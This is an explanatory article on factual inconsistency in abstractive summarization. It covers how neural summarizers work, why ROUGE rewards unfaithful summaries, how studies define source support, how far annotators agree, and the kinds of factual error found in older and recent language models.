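# Factual inconsistency in abstractive summarization and its limits on practical use

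## Abstractive summarization and how its factual errors came to notice

Automatic text summarization uses software to shorten a document while keeping its most important information. It is a long-standing problem in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Automatic summaries now appear in search results, news digests, medical records and government casework. A summary can read well and still contain statements that the document does not support. Researchers call this factual inconsistency, and many papers call the unsupported content "hallucination".

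### Extractive and abstractive summaries

There are two broad ways to build a summary. Extractive methods, as See, Liu and Manning (2017) define them in *Get To The Point*, assemble it from passages, usually whole sentences, that they copy out of the source (the text to summarize). Abstractive methods may produce words and phrases that the source does not contain, which is also what people usually do when they write an abstract. Take this short source:

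> The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma. Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks. Two withdrew because of headaches.

An extractive summarizer might return the second sentence, "Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks." This is accurate, but the reader cannot tell who "those" were. An abstractive summarizer might return "Patients with mild asthma suffered fewer attacks when they took the medicine." The wording is new and the content comes from two sentences, but the source supports all of it. The same summarizer might also return "Adults with severe asthma had fewer attacks over 12 weeks on the drug." The word "severe" is wrong, but the sentence is just as fluent, and a doctor who relied on it would apply the result to the wrong patients.

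Copying gives some protection against this kind of error, and for many years most research was on extractive methods. The argument for abstraction is that a good summary often needs things that copying cannot provide, and See and colleagues list paraphrase, generalization and the use of knowledge about the world. An abstractive system can also merge facts from distant parts of a document into one short sentence, and many of the errors described below arose in merging.

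### How a neural model produces a summary

Abstractive summarization became workable around 2015 with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015), Rush, Chopra and Weston trained a network on about four million pairs of news headlines and the first sentences of their articles. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues adopted a two-part design from machine translation, consisting of an encoder and a decoder.

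The encoder reads the source and turns each word into a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The decoder then produces the summary one word at a time. In the version that See and colleagues describe, each step begins with a set of weights over the source words, called attention, which determines how much each source word counts at that moment. The decoder combines the weighted source with a record of its own output so far, and from this it computes a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 50,000. The program adds a probable word to the summary and repeats the process. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the steps:

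P(summary | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | word 1, source) × P(word 3 | words 1–2, source) × …

In practice the program usually carries several partial summaries forward at once and keeps the most probable, a procedure called beam search.

Suppose the decoder has produced "Adults with" while summarizing the asthma trial. It might now give "mild" a probability of 0.70 and "severe" 0.15 (the figures are invented), so "mild" usually comes next. If the two figures are reversed, "severe" enters the summary, and the decoder chooses every later word based partly on it. The basic procedure has no later step that compares the finished sentence with the source.

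Training uses reference summaries, which people wrote for the same sources. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word in the reference. For the word "mild", the penalty is 0.36 if the model gave it a probability of 0.70 and 1.90 if the probability was 0.15. The training program averages these penalties over the summary and adjusts the model to lower them.

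See and colleagues added a way to copy words from the source. At every step, their "pointer-generator" model computes a number between 0 and 1 that divides the probability between producing a word from the vocabulary and copying a source word in proportion to its attention weight. This helps with names and numbers that the vocabulary lacks. It also makes the output more extractive, which mattered when researchers later began to count errors.

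### Reference summaries and ROUGE

Reference summaries are also used to grade other summaries. The usual tool is ROUGE, a software package from 2004 that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. The commonly reported score, F1, balances the share of the reference found in the summary against the share of the summary found in the reference. For ROUGE-1, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts.

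Suppose the reference for the asthma trial is "Adults with mild asthma had fewer attacks over 12 weeks on the drug." The three summaries above then score as follows.

| Summary | Supported by the source? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks." | Yes | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| "Patients with mild asthma suffered fewer attacks when they took the medicine." | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 |
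| "Adults with severe asthma had fewer attacks over 12 weeks on the drug." | No | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The false summary scores highest by a wide margin because it shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference. The accurate abstractive summary scores lowest because ROUGE does not count "medicine" as a match for "drug" in the reference.

This example was built to make the gap wide, but the same thing happens with real output. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) cites a news sentence in which officials had postponed the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme for returning refugees. In the neural summary, the Muslims themselves were postponed and the agency pulled out of Bosnia. Four of the summary's nine words also appear in the five-word reference headline, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 4 / (9 + 5), or 0.57, well above the average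 of about 0.34 for the same type of system on the full test set.

Grading against a single reference is also problematic because people disagree about what belongs in a summary. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged between 16 and 17 sentences, but three or more people agreed on fewer than one sentence per article. A reference is therefore one acceptable summary among many, and a low score may only mean that the model's summary included different content. ROUGE nevertheless remained the default measure of progress, even though it tracks faithfulness to the source poorly.

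### Two news datasets

A neural summarizer of this period needed hundreds of thousands of training examples, more than anyone was going to commission, so researchers used text that news sites had already published. Two of the resulting datasets appear throughout the literature, and they differ in a way that affects almost every error rate.

CNN/DailyMail, which Nallapati and colleagues adapted from a question-answering dataset, pairs online articles with the highlights that the articles' authors wrote. The version that See and colleagues used has about 287,000 training pairs. Its articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and its summaries average 56 tokens in three or four sentences.

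The dataset is close to extractive. News writers put the important facts first, so a program that copies the first three sentences does well. In tests by See and colleagues, it scored 40.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while their best neural model scored 39.5. Two years later, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues compared ten abstractive models with the same method and found that five scored below it.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to remove this shortcut. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opens with a professionally written introductory sentence. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. One article describes the deaths of a middle-aged man and a young girl on a named beach south-west of Lisbon, and its summary uses the phrases "a man and a child"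 and "a beach in Portugal".

XSum references are much more abstractive than those in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. About 36% of their words do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For two-word phrases, the figures are 83% and 54%. Copying the first sentence of an XSum article scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1, and even a program that uses the reference to pick the best sentence scores only 29.8.

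The difference matters because errors become more frequent as a summary moves away from the wording of its source. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries with questions and answers, reports this pattern for the models of the time. An error rate measured on CNN/DailyMail therefore does not apply to XSum, and an error rate reported without its dataset is hard to interpret.

### The first counts

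Early sample outputs already contained false summaries. In one source sentence used by Rush and colleagues, the White House warns Iran of possible new sanctions, but their system produced "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work". They noted that the subject was wrong, but treated this as a matter of word order and grammar. See and colleagues explicitly named inaccurate factual details as a shortcoming of neural summarizers. In their example, Nigeria's president-elect was confident of thwarting criminals and others behind the country's instability, but a standard model's summary had his administration confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

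Neither paper counted such errors, but Cao and colleagues did. They ran a standard neural summarizer on 100 sentences from Gigaword, the collection of news sentences and headlines that Rush and colleagues had used for training. They judged 68 of the summaries faithful and 27 false, with 5 too incomplete to judge. The system tended to treat words near a verb as its subject or object, as in the Bosnian example. *Trust but Verify*, a later survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), dates explicit research on faithfulness from Cao and colleagues' work.

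Gigaword summaries are single headlines. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) studied summaries of whole CNN/DailyMail articles, 100 from each of three systems. Nine paid online workers checked each summary against its article, sentence by sentence, and a summary counted as incorrect if any sentence was wrong. In a trial on 50 summaries, the combined verdict of nine workers agreed fairly well with that of two researchers (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

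The pointer-generator model of See and colleagues had errors in 8% of its summaries, compared with 25% and 26% for the two newer systems. Both newer systems nevertheless scored better on ROUGE, the field's own measure. Falke and colleagues attributed the difference in errors to abstractiveness, since the newer systems copied less, and found no sign that summary length explained it. In one incorrect summary, Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", whereas the source was describing his mother, the duchess.

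Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues read 200 summaries from a random mix of abstractive models and found factual problems in 60, or 30%. In one example, the article praised a teacher for tackling a student who had opened fire at a high school, but according to the summary, the teacher opened fire.

The samples are small, and with 27 false summaries in 100, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the high teens to the mid-thirties. All of the material is English-language news, and the 8% for the pointer-generator model shows how much the rate depends on the system. Later papers, however, repeated the upper end of the range. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cited the earlier counts as "up to 30%" and concluded that errors on this scale made automatic summaries "virtually useless in practice". It also reported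 that most of the errors involved names, numbers and pronouns, which are easy to get wrong and are often the reason people read a summary.

That verdict is stronger than the evidence behind it. The counts show how often the summaries were wrong, but they don't measure what happened to readers who used the summaries, or how the harm from an error compared with the time saved. A larger study at Google soon supported the concern itself. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues found substantial unsupported content in the output of every system they examined.

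### From specialized summarizers to general language models

The summarizers in the early counts learned the task from one dataset and imitated its style. From about 2022, researchers turned to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of general text and can then carry out a task from a written instruction. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 only a description of the task and compared its news summaries with those of models trained on summarization datasets. People overwhelmingly preferred the GPT-3 summaries, which also avoided the poor factuality that the older models had learned from their training data. Automatic measures, including ROUGE, could not grade the GPT-3 summaries reliably.

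*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) evaluates ten large language models. Instruction tuning, which is additional training in following written instructions, was the decisive factor in their performance, and model size mattered less. The researchers also found that the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail and XSum were poor, so they paid freelance writers for better ones. Human judges rated the best model's summaries as comparable to the freelancers'.

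This makes the old figure of 30% a poor guide to later systems, which are trained and used differently from the ones behind it, but it does not provide a new figure. People who compare summaries or rate their quality judge each summary as a whole, and they may favor one with a wrong number because it is better written. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed more than 40 studies from 2020 to 2025, still describe unfaithful and incorrect content as a major challenge for neural summarizers.

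## When a source supports a summary

For each of the early counts, people had to decide whether a source supported a summary. That is easy when "mild" asthma in the source becomes "severe" in the summary. Many real cases are harder, and researchers settle them by different rules, so two studies of the same summaries could report different error rates.

### Support as entailment

Most definitions of support use entailment, a relation from logic. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The trial enrolled 120 adults" entails "The trial enrolled more than 100 people", but the second does not entail the first. Under these definitions, a source supports a summary when it entails the summary. A summary that leaves something out cannot entail its source.

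Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, set this out formally. Let D be the source, E knowledge of the outside world, and s a sentence in the summary, and let ⊨ stand for "entails". A sentence that states a fact then falls into one of four classes:

- D ⊨ s: the source supports the sentence.
- D ⊨ not s: the source contradicts it.
- D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do: the sentence depends on outside knowledge.
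- Neither D nor D and E together entail s, and D does not contradict it: the sentence is fabricated.

E does not include knowledge of language, which every reader may use. If readers could not use it, no paraphrase would count as supported, because even recognizing "medicine" as a paraphrase of "drug" requires knowing what the words mean.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no logic. "According to the source" is added to the front of a statement, and the test is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. This requires the statement to be clear. Nobody can test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what date the sentence refers to. The annotators who labelled the summaries therefore first judged whether they could understand each summary on its own. They did not see the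 source at that stage, since readers who have it in front of them tend to fill in what the summary leaves unclear.

Maynez and colleagues point out that a source always entails its own first sentence, so a program can pass an entailment test by copying that sentence. The test doesn't measure whether a summary covers what matters, so omissions need a separate count.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source fully supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. A summary is often both, but it can be either one without the other. For example, if a source says "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. It has a strong smell," a summary that repeats the false second sentence is faithful but not factual.

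| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | "Water has a strong smell." |
| **Unfaithful** | "Water has no smell." | "Water boils at 80 °C at sea level." |

If the source describes water as having a smell, the summary "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. This example extends one from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that ten language models wrote and human annotators labeled.

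A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. This is easy to overlook because researchers usually assume that the source is correct. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) make this assumption about the news articles they use in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, and Ding and colleagues likewise assume that the source does not conflict with the facts. Outside a test set, sources often do conflict with the facts. If a medical record lists the wrong allergy, a faithful summary repeats the mistake, and comparing the summary with the record will not reveal it. How useful a low rate of unsupported content is to the reader therefore depends on how reliable the source is.

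### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Unsupported content can also be sorted by where its material comes from. Maynez and colleagues illustrate this with a BBC article written before a London mayoral election. Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination, his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and Boris Johnson was still mayor. One system's summary opened with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not say that Khan had held the office. This is an intrinsic error, which misrepresents material found in the source.

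Another system produced a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor. The article mentions no Nigel, so the name is an extrinsic error, one that adds material from outside the source. The article does mention UKIP, as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to attract, so calling him its leader misuses material from the source. A third system dated the election to 2016, which is true but also extrinsic, because the article did not give the year. The journalist's reference summary also included the year.

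Intrinsic content can also be true. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist who knows the connection might write "President Obama".

Studies define these terms differently. Bao and colleagues call content intrinsic only if the source contradicts it, and extrinsic only if it is untrue as well as absent from the source. Under their definitions, "2016" is not an extrinsic error. "Former London mayor" is hard to call intrinsic, since the article does not rule out that Khan once held the post. One study's count of extrinsic errors can therefore include true additions that another study leaves out.

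### Hard cases

An obvious inference passes the entailment test. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. A summary may say that he was 25 when the album was released, because that follows from the dates. In another example, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the summary gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is correct, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy.

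A source does not support a claim in a summary if it only makes the claim likely. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that parents rescued a boy from a pit before the emergency services arrived. The summary says they "jumped in". Perhaps they did, but they could also have reached down or used a rope.

The strict test rejects a true background fact that is missing from the source, even when common sense would accept it. If the source has "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden", the first name is an addition, though few readers would object. But common knowledge varies from reader to reader. An article in Ding and colleagues' collection reports that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary describes him as the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf know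 that the winner receives a green jacket, but to anyone else the tournament seems to be made up.

A summary that restates an allegation as fact fails the test. Suppose a newspaper reports that police say a man set fire to a warehouse, and the summary says that he set the fire. A reader can accept that the police said this without accepting that he did it. *TofuEval* (2024), a study of dialogue summaries, has a separate category for such errors, "stating opinion-as-fact". Ding and colleagues are more lenient. They let a summary state a quoted claim confidently if the source makes clear who said it, and they require a sign of uncertainty only for anonymous claims. They base this rule on how people read academic papers, and it may suit a cited statistic but is poorly suited to an accusation.

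A summary that drops a "may" from its source makes a similar error. "The drug may reduce attacks" does not entail "The drug reduces attacks", and *TofuEval* counts the change as an error of modality, the grammar of possibility and necessity. Adding a "may" is acceptable, because whatever is certain is also possible. Ding and colleagues, who use language models to detect inconsistencies, instruct them to accept wording that is weaker than the source and reject wording that is stronger. A summary that weakens every finding would be faithful by this rule, though it would understate the evidence.

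Whether a source supports a rounded number in a summary depends on what the summary is for. Bao and colleagues give the example of a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late in the source and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary, and they class it as a case on which people may disagree. The difference would hardly matter to a passenger, but a nurse would need the exact figure if a summary gave a dose of 2.75 milligrams as "almost 3 milligrams".

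The last case is the hardest to handle with a definition that applies to one claim at a time. Suppose a summary of the asthma trial reads: "The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma. Two withdrew because of headaches." The source supports both sentences, but a reader would probably conclude that the drug had done more harm than good, when it had reduced attacks.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such problems in summaries made entirely of copied text. People checked 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3%. Most were broken connections between sentences, such as a pronoun separated from the name it referred to. A further 4.9% of the summaries had no such fault but were still misleading. One implied that football players and professional wrestlers had won an eating contest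 by finishing 13 pounds of steak.

Researchers disagree on whether to call a summary unfaithful if the source supports each of its statements but the summary still misleads. By strict entailment, it is faithful. Rashkin and colleagues instructed their annotators to reject a summary that was misleadingly worded or lacked important context, and to judge it as a whole, because supported statements can together imply something the source does not support. Their rule is closer to what a reader needs, but it is harder to apply because annotators have to judge the impression a text leaves as well as its literal claims.

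### Should a summary add true facts?

Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on whether a summary may include unsupported content, such as the background facts in these examples. They accept such content if it is factual and makes the summary better. They argue that people naturally draw on what they know when they write summaries, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. A summary for a particular audience may also need explanations that the original readers did not.

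Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) agree in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples, the source refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A reader who sees only the summary needs that information to understand it.

Many test prompts instead restrict the model to the passage it receives. The company Vectara uses such a prompt for its ranking of language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. Bao and colleagues took their summaries from this ranking, and Ding and colleagues used the same prompt to produce new ones.

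One good reason for the strict rule is that it makes summaries easier to check. A reader can check a faithful summary against the source, but has to look elsewhere to verify an addition, even a true one. Ding and colleagues' annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page every time they labelled a sentence as dependent on outside knowledge. Software also has trouble with true additions, which Qi and colleagues found were the main weak point of language models used as detectors.

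A model that is allowed to add true facts will also add false ones. In the best of the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, 73.1% of summaries had unsupported content, and only about one in ten of those was true. Cao, Dong and Cheung got a more favorable result with a newer model, BART. They examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 of its XSum summaries and found that 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were false ones. The results differ partly because the earlier study counted a whole summary as false if it had a single false detail, while the later one judged each item separately. Even so, an added item in a BART summary was only about as likely to be true as false. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Newer models contain more factual knowledge, which strengthens the case for allowing additions but does not make them any easier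 to check.

A model may also use outside knowledge to contradict the source. One passage in *FaithBench* describes the drummer of the American band Rage Against the Machine and, separately, a German heavy metal band called Rage. Mistral-7B confused the two bands, and its summary incorrectly said that the passage was wrong to call Rage German.

A study's results depend heavily on which rule it adopts. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences and found that about 9% depended on outside knowledge, while about 15% were plainly unfaithful. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% fell into the uncertain classes, which consist mostly of sentences that depend on outside knowledge. The same GPT-5 summaries could therefore have an error rate of 6% under the permissive rule and over 20% under the strictest one. GPT-5 had received the prompt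 that forbids outside material, so the instruction alone did not prevent additions.

The choice should depend on what the summary is for. A news digest for the general public is better with Mr Juncker's title, and an error there is usually easy to correct. In a summary of a patient's record, a witness statement or a contract, the reader wants to know what the document contains and will assume that any addition came from it. If a note mentions a drug and the summary adds the condition that the drug usually treats, a doctor may read this as a diagnosis that somebody made. The strict rule suits these uses, even if it makes the summary less helpful. Editors have long avoided the conflict by putting their own additions in square brackets. A summarizer could also mark its additions, although someone would still have to check that they were true.

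### Benign, questionable and unwanted

Bao and colleagues gave their annotators a scale instead of choosing between the two rules. Content is "benign" if it is clearly unsupported but agrees with world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. Examples are Joe Biden's first name and a description of a university's student body as diverse when the source only gives figures on where students come from and how many belong to minorities. Content is "questionable" if it is not clearly unsupported and people may disagree about it, as with the late train. All other unsupported content is "unwanted". A summary that contains several kinds receives the worst label among them.

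The scale records a difference that a yes-or-no label would miss, but its boundaries are hard to apply. One *FaithBench* passage, dated February 2020, reports 77,984 confirmed "cases" in China and other countries, and the summary calls them cases of a disease. The published label for this addition is unwanted and extrinsic, because the source mentions no disease. But the benchmark defines extrinsic content as not factual, and the addition is surely true. In another passage, annotators accepted the word "film" for *Finding Dory* as benign because a reader could infer it or look it up.

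Ding and colleagues reviewed the labels and found other problems. A golf report described a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record from 2002. According to the summary, one player tied the record with his two holes-in-one. This is wrong, but of four annotators, one called it benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues replaced the two intermediate labels with narrower ones. The first is for sentences that the source supports only in combination with outside knowledge, and annotators must provide a reference for that knowledge. The second is for sentences with more than one reading that would receive different verdicts depending on the reading.

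Koupaee and colleagues had already studied ambiguity. One of their examples has Angela Merkel speaking "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". If this means that Trump commented on both subjects, the source does not support the sentence. If it means that she spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit, the source does support it. Professional linguists found that 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries (17%) were ambiguous, whereas Ding and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of their sentences as ambiguous. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since Koupaee and colleagues also count doubtful inferences and statements taken out of context as ambiguous. Two careful annotators can disagree about such sentences without either making a mistake.

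### How far annotators agree

Trained annotators agree well, but far from completely, on whether a source supports a summary. Maynez and colleagues had three people mark each word of 2,500 XSum summaries as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Agreement was higher, between 0.88 and 0.91, when annotators judged whether summaries with unsupported content were true. This is probably because they could look up the facts, whereas support depends on how much inference each person allows.

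Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators. Their agreement on whole CNN/DailyMail summaries was 0.69 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and was the lowest among the four kinds of text in the study. Even after gaining experience, the annotators took more than four minutes to judge each summary. Two of the researchers were generally stricter than the annotators. In question answering, most disagreements between the two groups over support arose where the source and the answer named someone differently, for instance by surname in one and full name in the other. The researchers were less willing to assume that both names meant the same person.

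Agreement also seems to fall as summaries become more abstractive. In *FEQA*, online workers judged sentences from several systems, none copied word for word from the source. On CNN/DailyMail, where the sentences stayed close to the source, between 76% and 95% of workers chose the majority answer, depending on the system. On XSum, where they were more abstractive, between 70% and 72% did. The paper's explanation is that people, too, find errors harder to catch in more abstractive text.

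The 95% figure exaggerates the drop because it comes from a system whose sentences the workers nearly always called faithful, which makes agreement almost automatic. Without that system, agreement still falls consistently, from 76–77% to 70–72%. These percentages also indicate less agreement than they seem to, because with two possible answers the majority is always at least half. Training appears to help, since Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of about 0.7 on XSum after two practice rounds.

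Agreement was lowest in *FaithBench*, which deliberately collects summaries that detectors disagreed on. Most of its 11 annotators were specialists in detecting unsupported content. Their alpha was 0.75 for the clear categories, faithful and unwanted. It fell to 0.68 when benign content counted as acceptable, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. These figures come from a second round, in which the annotators discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was as low as 0 in places, partly because even specialists missed errors that a colleague noticed.

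## The kinds of factual error in summaries

Summaries that annotators judge to be unsupported by the source can contain very different errors, such as a wrong date or an invented side effect. A reader needs different information to notice each kind. The mix of errors also seems to have changed as models improved.

### The FRANK typology

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies errors by the part of the text that is wrong. A statement can have the wrong relation (usually the verb), the wrong participants, or the wrong circumstances, such as a time or place. In a summary of several sentences, a pronoun can also refer to the wrong thing, or two true statements can be falsely connected. Content from outside the source, which other papers call an extrinsic error, is a separate category.

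The table gives one false sentence about the asthma trial for each kind of error. The source text is: "The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma. Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks. Two withdrew because of headaches."

| Kind of error | False summary | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | "The trial excluded 120 adults with mild asthma." | The verb in the source |
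| Wrong entity | "Those given the drug had fewer headaches over 12 weeks." | The whole source sentence, since a search for "headaches" finds a match |
| Wrong circumstance | "Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 months." | The exact period in the source |
| Wrong reference | "Two adults withdrew because of headaches. They had fewer attacks over 12 weeks." | To ask who "they" are, and then check |
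| Wrong link | "After two adults withdrew because of headaches, those given the drug had fewer attacks." | The way the source connects the two facts, since each is correct alone |
| Outside the source | "Those given the drug, an inhaled steroid, had fewer attacks." | The entire source, to be sure that it never names the type of drug |

A seventh kind of error is a sentence so ungrammatical that it has no clear meaning. This is the only kind that a reader can reliably spot without the source.

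Wrong references are easy to overlook even with the source at hand. Three people judged every sentence in the FRANK data. When two marked a wrong reference and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article supply the missing person without noticing that the summary never mentions them, which someone who reads only the summary cannot do.

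### What went wrong in older models

The FRANK data consist of 2,250 summaries, from five models on 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and four models on 250 XSum articles. Online workers who had passed a qualification test decided whether each sentence was factual and, if it was not, named the kind of error. By majority vote, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries had at least one error.

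The next table shows how often the main kinds of error occurred, as a percentage of each model's faulty summaries. BERTSum, BART and BertS2S are pretrained, meaning they were trained on large amounts of general text before being trained to summarize.

| Dataset and model | Summaries with an error | Wrong entity | Wrong reference | Wrong circumstance | Outside the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
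| CNN/DailyMail: basic encoder-decoder | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| CNN/DailyMail: Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| CNN/DailyMail: pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 0% | 4% |
| CNN/DailyMail: BERTSum and BART | 24–27% | 25–37% | 23–33% | 8–10% | 13–17% |
| XSum: pointer-generator | 96.9% | 28% | 1% | 11% | 34% |
| XSum: BertS2S | 83.7% | 25% | 0% | 23% | 38% |

On CNN/DailyMail, wrong entities and wrong references were the most common errors. On XSum, the most common error was adding information not found in the source, followed by wrong entities. XSum summaries are single sentences, so there is almost no opportunity for a pronoun to refer to the wrong thing or for statements to be falsely linked.

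Measured error rates can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Falke and colleagues found errors in only 8% of the pointer-generator model's CNN/DailyMail summaries, while FRANK reports 26.5%. FRANK also counts pronouns with nothing to refer to and sentences with no clear meaning, and wrong references and bad grammar together make up about half of this model's errors. The model copies heavily, and Zhang and colleagues found similar pronoun errors in fully copied summaries.

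The pretrained models made fewer errors on CNN/DailyMail mainly because they got relations, entities and circumstances right more often. Errors between sentences did not fall as much, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The figures for each kind of error are less certain than the totals. Even when all three workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, they agreed only moderately on the kind of error (a kappa of 0.39). They often confused wrong relations and wrong circumstances with outside content, because a relation that the article does not state can look like either a wrong relation or outside content.

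### What goes wrong in recent models

Recent language models seldom confuse people's roles, for example by calling a student's teacher the gunman. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They describe swapped names and reversed negations as coarse errors that checking software can now detect. They consider subtler distortions common in language-model summaries, such as changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. These tend to occur in claims that combine or reason from several parts of the source. The paper does not count these errors.

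For the asthma trial, the errors typical of recent models might look like this:

- **Inference stated as fact:** "The drug caused headaches in two adults." This is a reasonable guess, but the source does not say that the two had taken the drug.
- **Lost qualification:** "The drug reduces asthma attacks." The mild asthma, the adults and the 12 weeks have all gone.
- **Merged events:** "Two adults had fewer attacks on the drug but withdrew because of headaches." The source does not say that these were the same people.
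- **Wrong attribution:** "Doctors reported fewer attacks among those given the drug." The source does not say who counted the attacks.

All four sentences sound like something a careful writer might produce, and nothing in them would prompt a reader to check.

The evidence is strongest for the first kind of error, plausible additions. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, instructed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize clinical trial records using nothing else and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six dimensions. Summaries scored by far the worst on avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 for the accuracy of numbers and 2.73 for the handling of statistical claims. One person's scores for 51 summaries are weak evidence, but the three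 models had broadly similar patterns of scores.

In summaries of whole books, 95% of the errors were extrinsic, averaged over six models, according to *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025). Nearly all of the rest were wrong relations or wrong entities. On CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, outside content appeared in at most 17% of any model's faulty summaries. The length of the source may explain part of the difference, because it is hard to establish that a claim appears nowhere in a book. An annotator or a program that misses the relevant passage will wrongly count the claim as extrinsic.

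Some of these additions are harmless. In the difficult cases that Bao and colleagues collected, 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained "benign" additions and no worse errors, compared with 8% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Merging is harder to measure because it often depends on the source. Some passages in the same collection put two unrelated people from the same profession side by side to provoke a mix-up. These cases show that models merge people, but not how often they do so with ordinary text.

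A lost qualification can change a medical finding. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentions chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The small open model Qwen3 (8B) rewrote this to say that the disease was the cause. A doctor who relied on the new version might start treatment too early.

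Researchers have begun to check for such errors separately. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six checklist questions about certainty, such as whether a summary drops a "may", presents a hypothesis as fact, or turns one study's claim into a general consensus. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) adds errors about speakers and turns in a conversation, which earlier typologies had neglected. Neither addition shows how common the errors are.

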